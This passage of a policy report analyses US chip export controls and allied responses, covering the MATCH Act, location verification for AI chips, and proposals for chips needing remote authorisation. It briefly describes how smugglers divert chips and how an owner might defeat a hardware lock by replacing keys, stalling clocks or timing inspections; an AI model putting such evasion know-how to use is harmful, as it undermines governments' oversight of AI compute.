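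ASML argues that the bill would defeat its own purpose. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, told reporters in October that the act would speed up China's development of competing machines, according to a Reuters report cited in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026). Zhang writes for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, but ASML's executives have made the same case for years. The company has a lot to lose from the bill. Still, a Chinese factory that can't buy a Dutch machine has good reason to put up with a worse Chinese one while the manufacturer improves it.

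Supporters of the bill reply that Beijing already makes chip factories buy much of their equipment from Chinese suppliers, even though ASML is still allowed to sell them many of its machines. They would rather China try to build its own equipment without foreign components, so the bill also restricts sales to Chinese toolmakers. That would slow the toolmakers down, but nobody knows whether it would outweigh the extra demand for their products.

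The Senate text also sets a test for when Washington would stop treating a type of equipment as a chokepoint. Chinese production must cover 75 percent of demand in the countries of concern, and advanced chipmakers elsewhere must either prefer the Chinese tool to the market leader's or be indifferent between them. Few Chinese tools would pass today, and Chinese lithography tools are very far from passing.

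Finally, the US Bureau of Industry and Security may be unable to do the work the bill would give it. The bureau would have to review equipment and factories every year, assess how allies handle licences, and possibly process applications for Dutch and Japanese machines. Its former head told Congress that its data tools were inadequate even for its existing duties, and neither the House nor the Senate bill provides extra money for the added work.

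The threat of losing American technology may be enough to make large companies comply, as Samsung's quick response to the November 2026 chip rule suggests. Small parts suppliers are less visible, and Washington would need help from Dutch and Japanese officials to find them. Those officials would be less willing to help if they resented the law.

### Would Chinese factories stop without foreign engineers?

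Much of the argument over the bill concerns servicing, because China already owns a large number of foreign machines. If those machines could not run without the manufacturers' help, Washington could shut down much of China's advanced production without blocking another sale. The bill defines servicing broadly to include repairs, calibration, software updates, training and remote advice.

China's advanced factories already lost most of their American support in late 2022, but SMIC kept making 7-nanometre chips and YMTC later restarted advanced production.

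But Dutch and Japanese suppliers stayed, and SMIC still got technical advice from foreigners who weren't "US persons". The MATCH Act is meant to remove that help too. So the experience since 2022 doesn't show what would happen if all the foreign companies left at once.

Lithography would be China's weak point. China still relies almost entirely on foreign lithography machines, and Chiu (2026) judges in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* that its new immersion tools are not ready for production. Chinese factories have more alternatives for etching and deposition, where domestic toolmakers such as Naura are further along.

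Even an immersion machine would keep running after its support contract ended, until a part failed or its accuracy drifted too far. The factory could use stored spare parts, take parts from other machines, or hire the Chinese engineers who used to work for ASML. Output would probably decline over months or years, starting with the finest layers, which need the most precision.

Chinese factories are therefore much more likely to lose advanced capacity gradually than to stop, at least in the short term. The size of that loss would depend on how many servicing licences Washington grants, because the reported version of the bill no longer bans servicing outright.

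Washington may also need the bill less than its supporters suggest. Chiu argues that foreign servicing speeds up China's progress on its own tools and that existing US rules already offer a response. General Prohibition 10, a rule that the House committee's text mentions, forbids people to service an item under US jurisdiction that they know was exported illegally. The Commerce Department could try to apply that rule more widely without waiting for Congress, although it would still need evidence of a violation.

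### The Dutch campaign against the bill

The Dutch government has opposed the bill more openly than the other three governments. Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, criticised it to parliament in May and took his objections to Washington in June. There the government argued that the Netherlands must decide its own export controls as a matter of national sovereignty. The foreign ministry called the American approach "unacceptable between partners". In November, Sjoerdsma told parliament that the country would not let others dictate its policies. By then the government was also looking for support elsewhere in Europe.

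Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position on the MATCH Act at a meeting of EU trade ministers on November 30, according to a POLITICO report summarised in Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said, "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed." Several ministers raised the bill with the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, who joined by video. Zeiss, the German supplier of ASML's optics, had warned that the bill would place a disproportionate burden on European companies.

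Šefčovič also claimed that European controls were effective and that there was "no leakage". That is true only if leakage means illegal exports. The American complaint is mostly about sales and services that European rules allow.

The ministers' support has had little visible effect so far. Three days after the meeting, Scott endorsed the chip measures. The French trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, had said that Europe would see what Congress decided, and none of the officials quoted by Xinhua threatened countermeasures. Earlier opposition may have achieved more. The sponsors cut back the bill in April after complaints from industry and allies, and later negotiations reportedly softened the servicing rules. It's unclear how much of that was due to the Dutch government, since American toolmakers wanted changes too.

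Dutch legislator Nicole Maes called the MATCH Act "disastrous for ASML, and therefore also for the Dutch economy". IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), drawing on Het Financieele Dagblad, reports that the bill puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk. That is roughly the company's total sales in China this year if China accounts for 20 percent of its sales, as it expects. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because ASML could still sell older, non-immersion machines to many Chinese factories and supply foreign-owned ones.

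### Pax Silica, the voluntary alternative

In December 2025 the State Department also launched Pax Silica, an initiative with no deadline. Its members sign a non-binding declaration promising to cooperate on secure supply chains for AI, from minerals to chips and data centres. Japan and South Korea signed at the launch, together with Australia, Israel, Singapore and the United Kingdom, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India followed in early 2026. The Netherlands took part in the first summit but did not sign then, and Taiwan attended as a guest.

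Joining Pax Silica commits a government to very little, so the Japanese and Korean signatures are weak evidence that either country would accept stricter export controls. The Dutch hesitation is a little more informative, because the government held back even when Washington was not asking for any particular control. Washington could still use Pax Silica to offer the "positive incentives" that the Senate's version of the MATCH Act recommends, such as investment or guaranteed supplies of minerals.

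### What happened when Washington tried this in 1982

The United States has forced its controls on European companies before. After Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan stopped American companies from selling oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. The main target was a planned pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. In June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies using American technology under licence. Several European manufacturers had already signed contracts to supply turbines based on General Electric designs.

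European governments told their companies to ignore the ban. Britain used a law against foreign interference in trade, and France ordered the local subsidiary of the American company Dresser to deliver its compressors. Washington responded by cutting some of the companies off from American goods and technology.

In *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles v. Sensor Nederland* (1982), the district court in The Hague ordered an American-owned company in the Netherlands to deliver equipment for detecting underground vibrations. The company, Sensor Nederland, had refused because the equipment was going to the Soviet Union. The court held that international law gave the United States no jurisdiction over the sale.

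Reagan lifted the sanctions in November, less than five months after extending them. The allies had agreed to study their trade with the Soviet bloc and to strengthen controls on strategic goods, although France denied being part of any deal. Trying to force the allies to align did not stop the pipeline, but it may have helped produce the later cooperation.

In 1982 Europeans pointed out that Washington was still selling the Soviet Union grain while asking them to give up industrial contracts. Europeans in 2026 can make much the same complaint, because Washington has approved some Nvidia chips for sale to China. However, the same defence package would ban sales of the most advanced ones for at least 18 months.

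The differences from 1982 mostly favour Washington. The Europeans then wanted the gas and largely rejected the security argument, while the Dutch government already accepts that some chipmaking machines are too dangerous to sell to China. The turbine makers also already had much of the American technology they needed, whereas ASML needs a steady supply of American light sources, and many of its best customers depend on American technology. Even if a Dutch court ordered ASML to deliver a machine, it could not make Washington release the parts.

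In 2018 the EU forbade European companies to obey renewed American sanctions on Iran. The French oil company Total pulled out of a large Iranian gas project anyway, because it could not risk losing access to American banks and investors. ASML would probably make the same choice.

The Dutch government has also faced a smaller version of this choice, over ASML's older immersion machines. It took back the licensing by adopting the control itself, rather than ordering ASML to defy the Americans. If the MATCH Act passes, the government would most likely respond similarly, protesting loudly about sovereignty while quietly refusing enough Chinese orders to keep formal control of the decisions.

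## US rules for AI chips inside allied countries

Besides the MATCH Act, which covers machines that allies might sell to China, Washington has tried to set rules for AI chips that stay in allied countries. The AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 attached conditions to buying and using these chips, and the Chip Security Act, a bill now before Congress, would require a way to check their location. These two measures are the closest precedents for chips that need outside permission to run, because they concern what an allied company does with its hardware after the sale.

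### Where the four stood in the AI Diffusion Framework

The Biden administration issued the framework a week before leaving office. The framework required a US licence to ship advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions that depended on which of three groups the country was in. The table is based on Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025).

| Group | Members | Treatment of AI chips |
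|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 others, including the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | An exception for companies based there, and a presumption of approval for other applications |
| Middle | All other countries | A presumption of approval up to a national cap, then denial |
| Bottom | China, Macau, Russia and others under a US arms embargo | A presumption of denial |

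For 2025 to 2027, the cap for a country in the middle group was 790 million units of total processing performance, the US measure of computing power. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the cap allowed roughly 50,000 H100s. A government could get up to twice as much by giving Washington assurances about protecting the chips.

The rules therefore treated the four countries as favourably as any foreign country. A Dutch company buying chips for a data centre in the Netherlands still had to certify that it would not train the most advanced AI models for customers from outside the top group. Sellers had to report large orders to the US government. The licence requirement also covered transfers within a country, so a Dutch company needed a US exception to resell its Nvidia servers to another Dutch company.

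The strictest conditions applied to companies that wanted standing permission to build large data centres. A company from the top group could apply for "universal" status, which let it build almost anywhere outside the bottom group, within limits on how it spread its computing power. "National" status gave a company a large quota in one country. The applicant, and anyone else who ran the building or its networks, had to certify that they would follow security guidelines on ownership, chips and data, software and networks, and supply chains. They also had to promise not to train the most advanced models outside the top group without US permission. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gave companies until January 2026 to comply with three of the guidelines.

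A Japanese company building only in Japan could use the ordinary exception and avoid these guidelines. The framework also relied on promises and reports, and nothing in the chips enforced them. If a company broke its promise, the US government could punish it and block future sales, but the chips it already had would keep working.

### Why the EU protested

The framework split the European Union, placing ten member states, including the Netherlands, in the top group and 17 in the middle one. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) lists the 17, among them Austria, Poland and Portugal, and reports a complaint from members of parliament that the division threatened the single market. Under EU law, a company can move a server from Eindhoven to Warsaw as freely as from Eindhoven to Amsterdam, but the framework would have required separate American authorisation for the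 move to Warsaw.

Two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen (technology policy) and Maroš Šefčovič (trade), objected on the day the rule came out. They said they were "concerned" about the restrictions on some member states and argued that Europe was "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk" (*Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*).

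The commissioners wanted the whole EU to be able to buy American chips "without limitations". They were responding to the caps and the unequal treatment, although the phrase, taken literally, would also rule out usage conditions. Their protest is good evidence that European officials dislike Washington ranking their countries, but much weaker evidence about whether the Dutch government would accept a security condition that applied equally to every buyer.

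### What replaced the framework

Companies were supposed to start complying with the framework on May 15, 2025. That month, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework and would replace it. Morrison Foerster says that both allies and industry protested before the decision. American companies also stood to lose sales, so allied objections alone may not have been enough to bring about the withdrawal.

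Nothing fully replaced the framework for the next eighteen months. The November 2026 rule then formally removed most of it and introduced narrower controls. The rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. Shipments to qualifying American-owned companies in those countries are exempt.

None of the four is on that list, but the rule also controls data centres anywhere in the world that rent computing power to companies from China and certain other countries. This control starts above 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 H100s.

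A supplier needs a US licence to sell 1,000 H100s to a company in Osaka if it knows the company plans to rent them all to a firm from Shenzhen, even if the chips are already in Japan. The rule also covers an operator that begins with Japanese customers and later switches to Chinese ones. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Such restrictions would have little effect on a small operator that already has all the chips it needs.

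In one respect, the November rule is a closer precedent for remote authorisation than the framework was, because it makes a continuing use of chips in Japan or the Netherlands depend on American permission without needing a new law in either country. The United States also kept its claim to jurisdiction over advanced AI chips made abroad with American technology, wherever they are shipped. It can therefore regulate a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan and ships to Tokyo, although it no longer requires a licence for every such shipment.

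### What the Chip Security Act would require

Smugglers usually import AI chips legally into a third country through a shell company, relabel them and send them on to China, according to the researcher Erich Grunewald in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. He said shipments range from a handful of chips to about 10,000. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with illegally moving $2.5 billion worth of servers and AI technology to China, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik, citing NBC.

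Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties sponsored a House version. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), an August draft by the Republican who led the House effort, would give the Commerce Department a year to require some means of verifying a chip's location before anyone exports it, re-exports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country. The requirement would cover controlled chips sold for AI data centres, as well as computers containing those chips.

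Commerce could choose among several ways of doing this:

- Inspectors visit the data centre and count the chips.
- An American company, or a subsidiary of one, certifies that it still has all of its chips and controls them securely.
- The chip answers signals from a trusted server, which works out roughly where it is.
- Another method shows the location with "significant confidence".

Only American-owned companies could use the certification route. An American cloud company in Amsterdam might therefore only have to sign a form, while a Dutch competitor in the same city would have to accept inspectors or signals.

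Licence holders would also have to tell Commerce if they learned that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to a different user or had been tampered with. Commerce could verify who owned each exported chip and keep a record of its location and current user. The US government could therefore have a register of the AI chips in Japanese or Korean data centres.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a later version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Its main requirement, as quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, is "reliable verification" of whether a chip has been illegally diverted to a destination of concern. That is easier for an ally to accept, because an operator in the Netherlands could comply by showing that its chips are not in China, without giving their exact location. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, also points out that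 the text calls inspections "periodic", and an operator that knows when inspectors are coming can hide that chips are missing.

As of December 5, 2026, the Act is not law, but congressional leaders have reportedly agreed to include it in the annual defence bill with the MATCH Act. Support grew in November amid a controversy over Nvidia and smuggling. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* suggested that tighter chip controls might have enough votes to override a presidential veto. According to Faisal, the version in the defence bill would let Commerce require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. If that version keeps the one-year limit and passes this month, the requirement would start by December 2027.

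### How signal delay shows where a chip is

Satellite positioning does not work well for this purpose, because the signals are too weak inside data centres and easy to fake. The main alternative uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light:

1. A server at a known place sends the chip a fresh random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
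3. The server checks the signature, which shows that the right chip answered, and measures how long the exchange took.

The delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

*maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2*

Suppose a server in Amsterdam times the reply from a chip that should be in Eindhoven. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 × 4 ÷ 2 = 400 kilometres away. A reply from Shanghai, about 8,900 kilometres from Amsterdam, would take at least 89 milliseconds. Some radio links are faster than fibre, so a cautious official might use the speed of light in air, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. The limit would then be 600 kilometres, which still rules out China.

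A slow answer is much weaker evidence of where the chip is. If it takes 100 milliseconds, the chip might be in Shanghai, or in Eindhoven on a busy network. An honest customer can therefore fail the test and have to try again. A smuggler can't make a signal from Shanghai arrive sooner, so they would have to copy the chip's secret key and answer from a computer near Amsterdam, which is why the bill focuses so heavily on tampering.

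Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the location check is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to show that a chip is in the Netherlands rather than China, but not which of two neighbouring data centres has it or who is using it. A chip in Osaka that a Chinese company rents over the internet would pass every time, so location checks and the November 2026 rule address different problems.

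The cost appears to be small. Transformer reports that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, estimates the software change might cost less than $1 million and 100 to 500 new servers would cost about $25,000 each per year. The servers would therefore cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total, far less than the value of the chips. The cost could be even lower, because a demonstration with Nvidia's H100 used ordinary Google cloud servers.

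### Could the Act lead to a switch-off requirement?

Location checks don't stop a chip from working. The August 2025 draft of the bill states that nothing in it requires Commerce to demand features that hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing stops a chip from working outside an approved area. Supporters can fairly describe the bill as a way to find chips rather than control them.

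But the clause doesn't bar Commerce from requiring such features. The same draft would require officials to study improvements for up to two years, including any suitable method for "the prevention of unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of a chip. They would have to estimate each method's cost, its effect on performance, whether it would create new security weaknesses and how much an attacker would have to spend to defeat it. If Commerce identified improvements, it would have to make them compulsory within another two years.

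Requiring a chip to get regular permission to run is one way to prevent unauthorised use, so the study could lead to a remote authorisation requirement about four years after the bill becomes law. It could also plausibly find that the security risks are too great. The final text might drop or change these provisions.

The draft would have little effect on TSMC and Samsung's foundry business, because companies that only manufacture chips for others would have no duties under it. Chip designers would have to add the features. However, Commerce could extend American jurisdiction to competing foreign AI chips if their makers gained an advantage from omitting the features. A Korean or Japanese designer of AI processors could be affected even if it sold nothing in the United States.

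### What supporters and the industry say

Supporters present location verification as a modest measure. Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren said exported chips should be "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to", which is about what the signal method can do. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also called for exploring location verification. The August draft suggests that allies could benefit, because better tracking could lead to larger and faster shipments to more countries. According to Sputnik, three companies that develop tracking technology, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, made a similar argument in a letter to Congress and acknowledged that they would profit from the law.

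The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposes the bill. In March 2026 it called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him they could do the tracking (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). They never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when asked to confirm it.

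Nvidia's later actions support Foster's account. On November 30, 2026, it announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software already monitors more than 100,000 processors, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. It estimates location partly from signal delay (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). Nvidia gave no start date, and a company can verify location more easily on cooperative customers' machines than on smugglers'. Still, Nvidia's plan to require the software makes it hard to argue that the basic method is infeasible.

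The industry's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that foreign governments may buy from someone else if they suspect that a tracked chip could also spy on them or shut down. Huawei would be the most likely to benefit, although its chips are still worse and it can't make nearly enough of them. This objection is much weaker in the Netherlands or Japan than in countries with closer ties to Beijing. The Dutch and Japanese governments are unlikely to replace Nvidia with Huawei over a location check, but they might want their own officials to run the servers and hold the records.

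The four governments would also have reason to object to the unequal treatment. Nvidia's requirement applies to neoclouds outside the United States but not to American ones, and the August draft's certification route has a similar bias. These objections are inferences, not stated positions. Nvidia's announcement suggests that Washington may not need the four governments' agreement for location checks. A Japanese company that wants the newest chips will probably accept the software as a condition of sale, even if the Japanese government objects.

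### China's questions about backdoors

At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors (hidden ways into a device) in its H20 chip. The American tracking proposals appear to have added to the suspicion, according to Transformer.

Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches and argued that building them in would be a bad idea. There is no public evidence that the H20 had either. Beijing also had a commercial motive for raising doubts, because it wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. Signal-delay checks do not require a backdoor, because the chip only has to prove its identity, not reveal the data it is processing.

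Even so, Chinese officials had some reason to wonder what might come next. American legislators were publicly discussing chips that report their location, and the August draft would have had US officials study ways to stop unauthorised use. The issue was awkward for Nvidia too, because telling Congress that tracking was easy would give foreign customers a reason to ask whether their chips were already being tracked.

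An allied government could also ask who can change the software on American chips, and under whose orders, because its hospitals, banks and defence companies may come to depend on them. The dispute over Nvidia's H20 chip shows that a seller's denial won't necessarily settle the matter. The government would probably want to inspect the relevant code, but few governments have many people who could do that well.

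### How Washington changed its mind about the H20 and H200

While Congress debated how to keep American chips out of China, the Trump administration repeatedly changed which ones it was willing to sell there.

| Date | Decision on chips for China | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a licence for the H20, which stops sales | None that Nvidia could readily meet |
| July and August 2025 | Washington agrees to license the H20 | The US government gets 15 percent of the proceeds |
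| December 2025 | President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 | The US government is to get 25 percent |
| January 15, 2026 | Commerce ends the presumption of denial for the H200 and similar chips and reviews each application | Limits on volume, tests in the United States, checks on users |
| December 2026 | Congress prepares to ban Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months | Congress could also block licences for some other chips within 30 days |

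Washington was now willing to consider allowing sales of the H200 to China. By the US measure, the H200 has more than six times the computing power of the H20 and about three times that of the A100, one of the two Nvidia chips Washington first set out to withhold with its 2022 rule.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out the January conditions. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips in the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen its customers and keep out unauthorised remote users. The exporter must certify that the sales won't delay American customers' orders or take foundry capacity away from chips meant for the United States.

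Much of that capacity belongs to TSMC in Taiwan. The condition protects American buyers from a shortage, but not Japanese, Korean, Dutch or even Taiwanese buyers. The more lenient policy also applies only to exports from the United States. A distributor in Japan that applied to ship an H200 to a buyer in Shanghai would still face a presumption of denial. This restriction has a practical reason, because the laboratory tests have to take place in the United States, but it also leaves the business with American exporters.

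Faisal reports that by December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s and was telling investors not to expect revenue from China. It still made $2.4 billion there in the latest quarter from less advanced chips. On December 3, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. In 2025 he had said there was no evidence of any diversion.

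The reversals also weaken the case for tracking. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, told Transformer that location verification makes sense only if the US government cares about restricting China's access to chips. If Nvidia is shipping H200s to China under licence, there is less reason to make a Dutch company prove every month that its own H200s have not gone there. Tracking would still be useful for chips more advanced than the H200, and for keeping licensed chips away from military users.

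### Are allies tightening while Washington loosens?

The Netherlands and Japan have extended their equipment controls several times since 2023, and the MATCH Act would make them go further. Dutch and Japanese officials could reasonably complain that Washington wants ASML and Tokyo Electron to give up Chinese business while it lets Nvidia keep some. ASML probably earns about as much in China each quarter as Nvidia earned there in its latest quarter. A Chinese company can also use a finished AI chip immediately, but it needs a whole factory to use a lithography machine.

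The American reply is that chipmaking machines matter more than chips in the long run. A chip adds a fixed amount of computing power and is out of date within a few years, while a machine keeps making new chips. If foreign equipment let a Chinese factory process another 1,000 wafers a month and get 30 working AI dies from each, the factory would make an extra 360,000 dies a year, and could do so for a decade. Selling some chips might also help the controls by taking customers away from Chinese suppliers. Huang has long argued that keeping Nvidia out of China would leave the market to those suppliers.

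That reply makes the American policy coherent on paper. Washington could sell China older chips to reduce demand for Chinese ones, while withholding the machines China needs to make better ones. But the policy works only if Chinese companies come to rely on American chips, and Beijing has been trying to prevent that. Chinese chipmakers also can't meet domestic demand, so an imported H200 may add to China's computing power without reducing Huawei's sales.

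Whether chips or chipmaking machines matter more also depends on when advanced AI will matter most. If the critical period is the 2030s, the machines are more important, because they determine what China can make by then. If it is the next two or three years, as some American officials and AI companies believe, hundreds of thousands of H200s could do more for China than machines its factories have not yet installed.

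The planned ban on Blackwell sales may weaken the complaint that US policy is hypocritical, but it would not stop Commerce from licensing H200s, and 18 months is short compared with the time it takes to plan a chip factory. Allied governments have better grounds for complaining that US policy is unpredictable. The Dutch and Japanese control lists of 2023 are still in force and have grown, while US policy on selling AI chips to China changed direction at least twice in 2025.

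## Would the four accept chips that need remote authorisation?

Chips that need remote authorisation would slow down or stop without current permission from outside, unlike chips that only report their location. None of the four governments appears to have said whether it would accept such chips. Any answer must therefore be inferred from how they have treated other controls, and from how allies reacted when they feared the US could switch off something they already used.

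### Three proposals

The simplest proposal is an operating licence that expires. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed it in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The chip itself checks the licence, so a regulator can disable a smuggled chip by not renewing its licence. The report presents such mechanisms partly as relief for US allies, because ordinary export controls must be far-reaching to work and so risk alienating them.

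Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Interim Report*, proposed a more general approach called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. A second processor beside the AI chip enforces whatever rules it has been given, and a need for regular permission is only one possible rule. The processor can also prove to outsiders what the AI chip has done and will do. For example, a data centre in Korea could show that it had stayed under an agreed limit on training without revealing its data. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, see the main advantages in agreements between countries.

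Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, suggests in *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that large-scale AI hardware should run only if it gets signatures every week from three international bodies. If AI became too dangerous, the bodies could stop signing and take most of the world's AI computing power offline for a year or two. Consumer devices would be exempt. Buterin presents this as a fallback in case making companies legally liable for harm is not enough.

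### How a chip would check a signature

Suppose three organisations have to approve each week's work:

1. Each organisation creates a pair of mathematically linked keys. It keeps the private key secret, and the chip's designer builds the public key permanently into every chip.
2. Every week, each organisation uses its private key to sign a short message, such as "AI chips may run until the end of week 37".
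3. The data centre passes the signed messages to its chips, over the internet or on a memory stick.
4. Each chip checks the signatures with the public keys. Anyone can do this check, but only the holder of the private key can produce a signature that passes it.
5. The chip confirms that the messages are for the current week, so that nobody can reuse old ones. For this it needs a clock or counter that its owner can't turn back.
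6. If the signatures are valid, the chip resets a countdown. If the countdown reaches zero, the chip slows down or stops.

The check takes a tiny fraction of a second and reveals nothing about the chip's work. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that the check doesn't need a permanent internet connection, because an operator can renew a licence by physical delivery. A defence ministry could therefore keep its computers offline.

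Protecting the chip from tampering is harder than the cryptography, because the owner keeps the chip in a building they control and may be able to replace the public key, stall the clock or cut the circuit that stops the chip from running without authorisation.

### How far the engineering has got

Some of the parts needed for remote authorisation already exist. According to an article on CNAS's website (CNAS, 2024), Nvidia's AI training chips contain secure cryptographic modules. In November 2023, researchers at the Future of Life Institute and Mithril Security used an Intel processor's security module to demonstrate how hardware could restrict the use of an AI model.

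The part that would reliably stop a chip is much less developed. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (July 2026) cites a survey that found enforcement mechanisms were still mostly policy proposals, not designs engineers could build. The paper proposes slowing AI work when necessary, because a complete shutdown would also disrupt other work on the same system. An allied government would probably find a slowdown easier to accept, especially if a hospital's ordinary software kept running.

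The quickest way to require remote authorisation would be new firmware for the security hardware that chips already have, but a skilled attacker might only have to defeat one component. A more secure design would spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each would check for permission separately and stop essential operations without it, but this would require a new generation of chips.

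By one estimate, the more demanding mechanisms would take 18 months to four years of research, and it would be another four years before enough chips had them. If work started now, coverage would be widespread between about 2032 and 2034. Until then, older chips would keep running without a lock.

*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI if they wait. It proposes that chips should work only if they pass a tamper-resistant location check, which would make the check a form of remote authorisation. It also suggests selling fewer chips directly to small buyers and giving them access through large data centres instead. A small Dutch or Korean company would then probably rent from an American cloud provider.

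### What the four would have to do

Washington could require Nvidia to build remote authorisation into its chips. It would need the four governments mainly to make other chip designers do the same, and to keep chips without the feature out of their countries' data centres. The legal assessments in this table are inferences, since no government has tried to use its export law for this purpose.

| Action | Governments involved | Could existing export law support it? |
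|---|---|---|
| Foundries refuse designs without the lock | Taiwan, South Korea, Japan | Partly, by licensing exports of finished chips, but not for chips that stay in the country |
| Memory makers withhold HBM from unlocked processors | South Korea | Possibly for exports, if a group of partner countries adopts the same control |
| Toolmakers sell only to factories that require the lock | Netherlands, Japan | Probably for listed machines, through conditions on export licences |
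| Data centres install only locked chips | All four | No, this would need domestic legislation |

A foundry would struggle to tell whether a design contains a working lock. As the Sophgo case showed, TSMC can know very little about what it is making and for whom. Regulators could instead require designers to use a standard lock and have an approved laboratory certify it. Taiwan could then refuse export licences for chips without a certificate, a rule that would cover most of TSMC's AI chips. Japan would have to do the same for Rapidus, a state-backed foundry that plans to begin mass production in 2027.

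SK Hynix and Samsung could ask for the same certificate before shipping HBM. AI processors also need memory, so this would catch a designer who had found a foundry willing to make the chips without a certificate. But South Korea would first have to agree the control with other countries.

The Dutch government could in principle license ASML's exports to Taiwan on the condition that chips made with the machines require remote authorisation. This would be hard to enforce against TSMC, because withholding machines would cut the supply of locked chips as well as unlocked ones, and the machines TSMC already has would keep working. The condition would be more useful against a new factory built to avoid the rule.

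Export law can't ban unlocked chips that are already inside a country, so a Dutch ban would need new legislation, probably at EU level because computers move freely between member states. As with location checks, the US might not need such a ban, because companies that wanted Nvidia's best chips would have to accept the lock. The Dutch government would only have to tolerate the arrangement, as governments often do with measures they would never pass themselves.

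### Giving up sales or giving up control

When the Dutch government refuses ASML an export licence, the company loses an order from China, but Dutch banks and hospitals are unaffected. The cost can be large, but ministers can estimate it and decide differently on the next application.

Remote authorisation would ordinarily cause very little disruption, since the signatures would arrive and the chips would run. But an ally would lose the assurance that its own computers will keep working even if it quarrels with whoever holds the keys. Nobody can sensibly estimate the size of that loss, because it depends on how much of the economy relies on AI at the time and on how the key holders behave.

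The record on equipment controls is therefore a poor guide to whether the four would accept these chips. It shows that the Netherlands and Japan will give up some Chinese revenue for security reasons they partly share, but it gives almost no evidence of whether they would let someone else stop machines that their own citizens depend on. South Korea's situation is a little more comparable, because Samsung and SK Hynix need American permission every year to keep supplying equipment to their Chinese factories. But those factories are abroad, and losing a licence would make them decline slowly rather than stop at once.

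An ally also couldn't count on breaking the lock in an emergency, because a lock strong enough to resist Chinese engineers would also be hard for Dutch engineers to break.

### Who would hold the keys?

Suppose *n* organisations hold keys and a chip needs signatures from any *k* of them. To stop the chips, enough holders have to refuse that fewer than *k* are left:

*refusals needed = n − k + 1*

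If the United States holds the only key, it can stop the chips alone. Under Buterin's rule, which requires all three signatures, any one of the three signing bodies can stop them. If the United States and the four governments each hold a key and three signatures are enough to keep the chips running, three holders would have to refuse to sign. The United States would then need two allies to help it stop the chips, but the Netherlands also couldn't stop a dangerous American training run by itself.

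A rule that makes an emergency pause easy therefore also makes coercion easy. It makes accidents more likely as well. Suppose each holder has a one in a thousand chance of failing to sign in any given week, because of a strike or a software fault, say, and that the failures are independent. If all three out of three must sign, the chance of at least one stoppage in a year is

*1 − 0.999^(3 × 52) ≈ 14 percent*

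If three of five signatures are needed, the chance falls to about one in two million. A grace period of a few weeks would greatly reduce the 14 percent. But a software fault that hit several holders at once would make the three-of-five system much less safe than calculated.

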